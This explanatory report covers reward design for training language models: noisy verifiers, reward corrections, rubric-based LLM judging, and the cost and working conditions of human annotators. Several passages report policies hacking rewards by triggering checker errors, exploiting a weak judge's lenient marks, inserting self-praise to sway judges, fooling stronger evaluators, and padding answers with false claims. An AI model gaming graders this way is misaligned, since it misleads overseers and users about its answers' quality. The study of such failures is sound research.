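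To catch false negatives, a small language model can recheck the answers that a fast rule-based checker rejects. One such model, the 1.5-billion-parameter TinyV, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

The second check can easily do more harm than good. Suppose the rule-based checker from the table above, with ρ− = 10.4% and no false positives, passes the answers it rejects to the LLM verifier from the same table. If their errors are independent, ρ− falls to 1.7%, but ρ+ rises to 33.6%, and J drops from 0.90 to 0.65. The second verifier would improve J only if it accepted fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers. TinyV's developers didn't report its false-positive rate.

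Statistical correction leaves the check as it is and adjusts the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two versions. The first replaces the observed reward r with

(r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. A correct answer then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The corrected reward is right on average, but it varies more than the original. When J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is close to zero, dividing by it makes the reward very unstable.

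The second version needs only ρ−. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ− and rejected ones a weight of ρ− − 1, here +0.3 and −0.7. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.6, so the expected update points in the right direction. Cai and colleagues estimate ρ− during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. In both versions, the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it.

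According to Gupta and Joshi, the second version gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers over a plain rule-based reward. It failed in a study where the reference answers were wrong in the same ways as the model's answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Both versions assume that a check's errors don't depend on what the answer contains. That assumption fails when a policy learns to trigger the errors, and neither version has been tested in that situation.

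Occasionally using a trusted check helps with triggered errors. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker once every ten steps, runs that had stalled mostly recovered, but runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct working. Most real tasks have no perfect checker, and a developer who could run one that often would have little use for the faulty one.

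Human auditors can catch faults that no formula can, such as a test that contradicts the request, but they are slow and make mistakes. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified before later reviewers found its faults. Zhang had to abandon a first audit of 24 programs because 8 of the verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the audit that replaced it, 6 of 20 verdicts were overturned. As the rules for the full audit became more careful, the share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.8% to 47.6%.

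An audit before training covers only the answers the policy gives at that point. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the check's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls, someone needs to read the rollouts.

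## How are written standards used as a reward where no test exists?

Comparing numbers or running a function can't show whether a doctor would approve of an answer about a patient. Developers can still automate the grading if somebody writes down what a good answer should do and a language model judges each rollout against that text. The reward then depends on how the model interprets ordinary language, unlike the result of a unit test.

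### Constitutional AI and labels made by models

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early version called Constitutional AI. Their standard was a list of general principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers, and they used it in two stages. First, a chatbot answered a prompt, criticised its own answer against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate these rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle. These picks replaced human preference labels on harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on them, as in ordinary RLHF.

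Training on preference labels made by a model became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared it with RLHF on summaries and dialogue, and people rated the resulting models about equally.

RLAIF is attractive for its low cost and its flexibility. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers often change their safety rules, and human labels collected under the old rules must then be adjusted or collected again. With a written standard, developers can edit the text and have the model relabel the data. But the method works only where the model is a good judge, and a principle that applies to every prompt is necessarily vague. For example, a judge can't work out the right dose of a drug from "Prefer the less harmful answer."

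### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading an answer. It avoids vagueness by being specific to one prompt. The idea comes from schools, where a scoring guide helps different teachers mark the same essay alike. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had people write rubrics for about 3,400 training prompts. The rubrics averaged 10 criteria for general requests and 18 for science problems. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and make sense without the others.

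An LLM judge reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Each criterion also has a weight w, which is negative for a penalty. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues use, the reward is

reward = (sum of w × g over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

One sample question published by Scale AI asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The first three criteria below and their weights follow Scale AI's rubric. The penalty is simpler than the original and has a heavier weight.

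| Answer | Calculates the deficit (+5) | Recommends about 150 mEq (+5) | Explains the partial dose (+4) | Recommends all 780 mEq at once (−6) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.64 | +0.41 |
| C | Yes | No | No | No | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| D | Yes | No | No | Yes | −0.07 | −1.41 |

The last column shows each answer's advantage if GRPO compares these four. Without the penalty, C and D would both get a reward of 0.36 and an advantage of −0.88, so training would treat an incomplete answer and a dangerous one alike.

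*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses another formula, which gives credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The four rewards become 1.00, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25. The advantages stay the same because GRPO's normalisation cancels the change of scale.

The wording of a penalty matters more. In one of Scale AI's sample science rubrics, a criterion with a weight of −1 requires the answer not to make a certain mistake about solubility. If the criterion is read literally, an answer that avoids the mistake meets it and loses a point. In its training runs, Scale AI worded such criteria positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weights.

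Developers can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score, instead of combining separate scores for each criterion. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that this can take less compute but hides how much each criterion contributed.

### Training on rubrics

Much of the evidence on medical rubrics is based on HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test models, not to train them. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each conversation has its own list of weighted criteria, which an LLM judge marks one by one.

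In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and the GRPO algorithm used the scores to update the model. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than training on the same judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well because it missed what each question required. Having the judge read the rubric and give a single score worked better overall than adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met.

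The HealthBench result needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would score well on both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way because its questions have fixed answers.

Rubrics can also reduce the number of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. The reward combined a judge's marks for each query, from 0 to 2 on four criteria, with a measure of how well the search worked. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. However, the search measure relied on known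 answers, so the experiment only partly tests training without a checkable answer.

### Who should write the criteria?

Scale AI compared the sources of rubrics directly by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on the held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
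| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to rank, so a model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful for training as the physicians' own. Much of this is due to the reference answer. Showing it to the judge without a rubric added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Scale AI's conclusion that purely model-written rubrics fall short depends on which model writes them. The 32.0% came from rubrics by o3-mini, while rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a reference answer led to 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians'.

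A second comparison found a much larger advantage for criteria written by people. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. LLM judges then chose between the answers using either these criteria or their own.

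| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

More computation didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per request, but 58.0% with the full list it wrote itself.

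When models wrote the rubrics, they often missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of model-written criteria matched nothing in the human lists. Some of these may still have been sensible, since the human lists contained only what the annotators considered essential.

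The two studies are consistent with each other. In RubricBench, models wrote their criteria from the request alone, with no reference answer. Zhang and colleagues also selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. This selection explains why some judges did worse than guessing, and it makes good criteria unusually valuable. The gap of about 27 points therefore shows how much a model can miss on hard cases, and the loss when training on ordinary prompts is probably much smaller.

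One compromise is to have experts correct a rubric drafted by a model. When language models wrote rubrics for *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical model, the lists were too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case. Medical experts therefore defined the dimensions to assess, models proposed criteria, and clinicians selected the relevant ones and weighted them from −10 to 10. Models then expanded these examples into a larger set. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each proposed criterion and suggest changes, and only criteria with at least two votes are kept.

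There is less direct evidence that having experts correct rubrics works better than the alternatives, because neither Scale AI's experiment nor RubricBench includes such rubrics. In RubricBench, CheckEval, which starts from general criteria chosen by people, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, more than any other method. But with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, it was less accurate than OpenRubric, which recovered 47.5%. This suggests that covering more of what people care about may not help if the list also contains many irrelevant criteria.

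### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Even with human-written criteria, the judges in RubricBench got at least about 15% of the pairs wrong. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

During training, a policy can learn to exploit such mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and had three leading models check the answers against them. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three models found the criterion unmet.

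With the weak judge, the share of new marks that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Each condition had only one training run, but the weak judge's pattern in medicine also appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

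The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong marks into three types of similar size. In the first, an answer met only part of a criterion, for example by recommending a partial dose of bicarbonate without giving the reason. In the second, the judge inferred something the answer didn't say. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Both judges made these mistakes in almost the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first type, but the other two come from lenient reading.

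Some policies also learn to praise their own answers. Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier work in which a policy learned to include claims such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

Adding up weights can rank a harmful answer above a harmless one even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. Suppose a fifth answer about bicarbonate meets all three positive criteria but ends with a summary telling the doctor to give the full 780 mEq. It earns (14 − 6) / 14 = 0.57, more than the harmless but incomplete answer C. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), another survey, describes rules that prevent this. A safety criterion can act as a veto, or the reward can be zero unless the answer meets every criterion. The second rule turns the rubric back into a pass-or-fail test, but it produces more unanimous groups.

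### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to detect carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, as does one that stays on topic. They also prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so leaving out a minor preference does little harm, but leaving out accuracy could do a lot.

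Mahmoud and colleagues found a striking example in their medical run with the stronger judge. Three leading models compared answers from before and after training. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training changed the rubric-free ratings as follows:

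| Quality | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

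This explanation is based on correlations, and the rubric-free judges were also models, so their preferences may not match those of patients or doctors. But LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than the opposite result would have been.

Physicians' rubrics have this problem too. In HealthBench, criteria that require something to be present carry 76.1% of the weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same conflict between judgements made with its rubrics and those made without them. A higher HealthBench score can therefore come partly from answers that cover more, even if they are worse to read. Scale AI's earlier gains on the benchmark may also have come partly from broader coverage.

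An incomplete rubric is usually better than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria lowered the score only gradually.

### Updating the criteria

Developers can add missing criteria during training, based on the policy's answers. Rezaei and colleagues propose OnlineRubrics, a method in which a model compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, typically about eight, which count towards the reward alongside the human-written ones. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. The model can also miss criteria, but comparing two actual answers gives it more information than the prompt alone.

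Several other methods address the same problem at different points in the process. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list but can't add criteria that the rubric is missing.

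### Penalising padding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding specific penalties or giving existing ones more weight, but they didn't test either. In Scale AI's earlier study, removing all the penalties left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. However, a model had written those penalties, and Scale AI suspects they were too generic, since predicting a policy's typical mistakes takes human experience. HealthBench is also a poor test of penalties, because it gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

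A program can catch some kinds of padding. Bansal and colleagues reduce the search part of the reward when a query contains conversational filler, runs over several lines or exceeds 240 characters. An opening such as "Here is your query" reduces that part by a quarter. A length limit suits a search query, but a medical answer sometimes has to be long, and then only a judge can tell padding from useful detail.

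### Checking rubrics and judges against people

Before training, developers can check whether the scores agree with human judgement. Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades. The explanations became the rubric, much as EnGRICH turns critiques into lists of key points. The researchers then checked the judge's scores against held-out human grades, and trained the policy only after the scores ranked good queries above bad ones. Rezaei and colleagues chose their judge by comparing several models with human graders and weighing accuracy against cost.

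Such a check can expose a bad rubric as well as a bad judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's text scored 4.2 points higher on average than expert writing under the first rubric for scientific writing. The researchers showed another model where the rubric failed and had it propose revisions, telling it to look for real quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship. After several rounds, expert writing scored 2.76 points higher than the model's text on papers not used for the revisions. A rubric could still pass this test partly by rewarding the experts' style.

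Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign for use during training that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's reward, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

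Replacing the judge with a stronger model doesn't remove the need for human graders either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with judges that reason before answering also learned to fool the stronger model used to evaluate them. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

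## What does each form of feedback cost?

Developers pay for a human judgement every time, but they pay for a test once and can spread its cost over every rollout it grades. Two short formulas describe the difference:

cost of a human judgement = hourly pay × time

cost of an automated reward = cost of building the task / rollouts graded + cost of running the check

Neither formula includes the computing power for rollouts or the work of catching bad labels and faulty tests and replacing tasks the policy has mastered. These can cost more than the feedback itself.

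### A worked comparison

CH-Wang and colleagues timed a comparison of two long answers at 419 seconds, and a version with marked passages at 455 seconds. At $30 an hour, the first costs $3.49 and the second $3.79.

Suppose a developer buys a coding task and its tests for $1,000. If the policy attempts the task 64 times in each of five training runs, the purchase price works out to about $3.13 for each of the 320 rollouts, excluding compute.

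The $3.49 comparison covers two answers and becomes one training example for a reward model, while the $3.13 automated reward covers a single rollout. The task's price also includes the prompt and the software around it, which the labeller's wage doesn't. The two forms of feedback differ even more in how many prompts they cover. For $1,000, a developer can get 286 comparisons, each on a different prompt, or 320 automated rewards for the same problem, all affected by any fault in its tests.

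The assumption that matters most is how often the developer reuses the work. The task is cheaper per unit than a comparison only if it grades at least 287 rollouts. Developers may drop a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time, so a quick learner makes tasks expensive:

| Price of the task | One run (64 rollouts) | Two runs (128) | Five runs (320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $1.56 | $0.63 |
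| $1,000 | $15.63 | $7.81 | $3.13 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $15.63 | $6.25 |
| $20,000 | $312.50 | $156.25 | $62.50 |

Labels can be reused as well, through the reward model. At $3.49 each, 50,000 comparisons cost about $175,000. If the resulting reward model scored 9.2 million rollouts, equivalent to 64 answers for every question in DeepSeekMath's training set, the labels would cost 1.9 cents per rollout, which reverses the ranking. Critiques can be reused in the same way once a model has learned to write or score them. However, the reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes, so part of the $175,000 must be spent again each round.

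### Prices of labels and critiques

Prices for a single judgement vary widely, mainly because some texts take much longer to read than others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the platform Prolific labelled short TikTok comments for hate speech. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, spent between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated the price of a preference pair from an older project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) gives times instead of prices, so the table applies the same $30 an hour to them. The table also applies this rate to the 50 minutes that OpenAI's reviewers spent on each critique of code in the CriticGPT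 study.

| Human work | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Label on a short comment | $0.08 |
| Preference pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 |
| Preference pair, estimate by Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 |
| Comparison or marked errors, one question (6 minutes) | $3.00 |
| Comparison of two long answers (419 seconds) | $3.49 |
| Written answer to one question (15 minutes) | $7.50 |
| Critique of code (50 minutes) | $25.00 |

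Models do similar work for far less. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations and had a model choose between the answers for 1.0 cent per pair on general requests and 1.9 cents on summaries. *Text2Grad* (2025) reports that model-written comments on marked passages cost 0.36 cents per sample. These prices exclude the cost of developing the models.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared what a fixed budget buys in human and model-made preference data. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on one or the other, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with DPO. With model-made data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. A budget of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 human comparisons, and at those budgets human data never did better than model-made data. At $13,000, human data on general requests overtook the best model-made result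 for two of the three models, but on summaries it never caught up. Training on $300 worth of human comparisons cut one model's win rate on summaries from 41% to 20%, and it took about $7,800 worth to recover the loss.

This comparison is less favourable to model-made labels than it looks. An LLM judge decided the win rates, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The answers differed as well as the labels. A model already trained as an assistant wrote all the synthetic answers, while the human data on summaries dates from 2020. The result also depends on the price of human labels. At 10 cents a pair, the lowest figure in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 human comparisons would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000.

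Developers usually buy new human labels in bulk. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still refining the instructions. If they discard a third of all labels, the $3.49 comparison costs $5.24 per usable label. Buyers have to book labelling for popular subjects such as coding weeks ahead, and the labels may be out of date by the time their training software is ready. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model.

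### Prices of rubrics, tasks and environments

Writing a rubric takes longer than comparing answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a project at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took several hours. At $30 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $90, or about 28 cents per rollout if spread over 320 rollouts.

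A rubric also needs a judge for every rollout. Science prompts in the study by Rezaei and colleagues had 18 criteria on average, so a judge that marks each criterion separately would make 5,760 judgements over 320 rollouts. GPT-5.2 labelled the TikTok comments for about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, the judging would add about $6, or 2 cents per rollout. Answers much longer than a comment would cost more to judge.

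The best public figures for tasks with automated graders come from Barber and Denain's January 2026 article for Epoch AI, which draws on interviews with 18 people. Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

Two founders of companies that build environments said independently that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That would make sense if a seller could otherwise expect to sell the same task to four or five customers. Exclusivity would raise the buyer's cost from $3.13 per rollout to between $12.50 and $15.63.

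Some tasks also need simulated software. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the cost of a copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks, and developers reuse it for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, the website copy adds about $100 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy adds about $1,500. Coding environments more often hold one task each, because setting up a project's files is relatively cheap.

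Automation can lower the price of coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, used a language model to work out how to install each project, and ran the tests before and after each fix. Of these, 21,336 tasks (4.7%) passed the filters. SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code and keeping those that break at least one test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which would have cost almost $25 million at $1,000 each.

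### How much compute does a task use?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more per task, because compute makes a bad one expensive. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. Their estimate runs as follows:

- One rollout uses 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, it costs $7.50.
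- A group of 64 rollouts costs $480.
- Five training runs cost $2,400.

The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast. In August 2025, they put the average for advanced tasks at about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs, and expected the average to grow fivefold within a year. They also predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still lower.

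The main objection is that rollouts cost far less than $7.50. A developer runs its own model for less than it charges customers, and many training tasks are short. If a rollout costs between 10 cents and $1, the same 320 rollouts cost $32 to $320. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because the developer could have sold that computing power instead. This is reasonable when customers are waiting for capacity, but it overstates the cost when the chips would otherwise be idle.

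How much review is worth paying for depends on which estimate of compute cost is used. If better review lowers the share of unusable tasks from 30% to 10%, it saves an average of $480 per task in wasted rollouts when compute costs $2,400 per task, but only $6 to $64 when compute costs $32 to $320. Faulty tasks can also reinforce bad behavior in the policy, so these savings are a minimum estimate of the benefit of review. But a high compute cost doesn't by itself justify spending as much on reviewing a task as on running it, because additional review may find few further faults.

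Developers seem to spend much less in total on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They put OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion, although that covers much more than reinforcement learning.

### Quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Having a second person solve a task, to prove that it's possible, also costs money. If one programmer takes five hours to write a task and another takes three to solve it, the labour cost rises by 60%.

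Preference labels are also difficult to check because careful people often disagree, so one unexpected choice doesn't reveal a careless annotator. Suppose the vendor mixes in test comparisons whose reference labels are about as reliable as other annotators' labels. A careful annotator will match them about 73% of the time, and someone who clicks at random will match them 50% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 46 test comparisons. At 419 seconds each, that is more than five hours of work and $160 per person. With perfectly reliable reference labels, about 18 comparisons would be enough. Someone who is careless only when tired is much harder to detect.

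*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats paying annotators as a contract problem. The company chooses how to pay, and the annotator then chooses how much care to take. The paper doesn't assume bad intentions, since exhaustion and lack of expertise also produce poor labels. Paying for measured quality gives annotators a reason to be careful, but the company first has to measure that quality, and an honest annotator with unusual taste may lose money.

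The simplest check is to have several people do the same work, which multiplies the price. Having three people judge each pair raises the cost of a comparison from $3.49 to about $10.50.

### From crowd work to paid experts

In late 2025, several companies cut general annotation work. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that xAI dropped more than 500 data labellers to prioritise specialists, and that Scale AI cut a team of generalists. Mercor ended a project for Meta that had involved more than 5,000 people at its peak and included ranking models' answers. The company then offered the contractors a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21, as Ngo (2025) also reports in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. One person who accepted told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Mercor called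 the information inaccurate without saying which part, and said it always describes the work as temporary.

Meanwhile, demand for professionals grew. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's report for CNN, follows Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who tests models with cases from her own practice and corrects misleading or unsafe answers. Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics they write after consulting colleagues in their field. Software engineers are the most sought after, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law.

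The Swedish business site Dagens PS compiled pay rates in September 2026, mostly from Mercor's own pages. The last column shows what a 419-second comparison would cost at each rate.

| Kind of work | Pay per hour | Cost of one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | $1.40–2.91 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $3.61 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | $6.98–17.46 |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | $6.98–20.95 |
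| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | $12.80–29.10 |

Pay also depends on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, compares rates from 7 November to 4 December 2026. The median advertised rate for software and IT work was $110 an hour at the best-paying platform and $30 at the worst-paying. For medicine and nursing, the corresponding medians were $180 and $37. Some of these gaps arise because platforms hire in different countries.

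Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person per day, or roughly eight paid hours a week at the company's stated average of $111 an hour. Dagens PS relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

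Developers pay more than the wage, because the vendor takes a share. According to the Turkish news site bianet, Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion in June 2026. Its payments to workers, at $4 million a day, come to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of that revenue. At that ratio, a developer would pay about $41 for $30 in wages, and $4.78 for the $3.49 comparison.

### How working conditions affect the data

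A communications expert whom bianet calls Victoria joined a project for a leading AI developer. The client soon sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and Victoria spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen, looking for tasks. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and misclassification of contractors.

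Shorter time limits make labels cheaper but can also make them less accurate. If labels are right 84% of the time and their errors are random, each carries about 0.37 bits of information. At 75% accuracy, each carries about half as much, 0.19 bits. Halving the time per comparison therefore lowers the cost per bit only if accuracy stays above roughly 75%. Victoria's account includes no measurement of label quality, so it is unclear whether her project's labels were above that threshold.

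Time pressure can change what annotators do as well as how often they make mistakes. An annotator who loses pay after a fixed number of minutes has a reason to run one easy test on a merging function instead of looking for a case that breaks it.

Unstable projects make the task harder to learn. The Mercor worker in Dzieza's feature, who goes by Katya, had been writing prompts and rubrics for two days when the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Nobody had told her which company's model she was training or what the project was for. Her next project began with an online introduction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. A vendor that needs five hours of test comparisons to recognise a careless annotator will have little time to use the result if the project ends within days.

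Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) quotes another passage from the feature, in which workers asked how long a new batch of tasks would last so they could decide whether to sleep. When nobody answered, they exchanged tips on staying awake. *How Humans Help LLMs* lists exhaustion among the causes of poor labels. Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to guidelines. When rubrics change without explanation, two careful people can apply different versions and appear to disagree about the answer.

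Non-disclosure agreements, which Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes as hefty, make such problems harder to study. The article also reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent, so accounts from people who left in frustration may not be typical of the whole workforce.

Annotators may also use a language model to do the work. A researcher told Barber and Denain that preventing this is part of daily quality control, but the interviews don't show how common it is. A developer that pays $3.49 for a comparison made this way gets a judgement it could have bought from a model for a cent or two. The label is also recorded as human, so the developer can't tell that it may contain the same errors as the model-made labels it was meant to check. If a third of the labels came from models, each real human judgement would cost $5.24.

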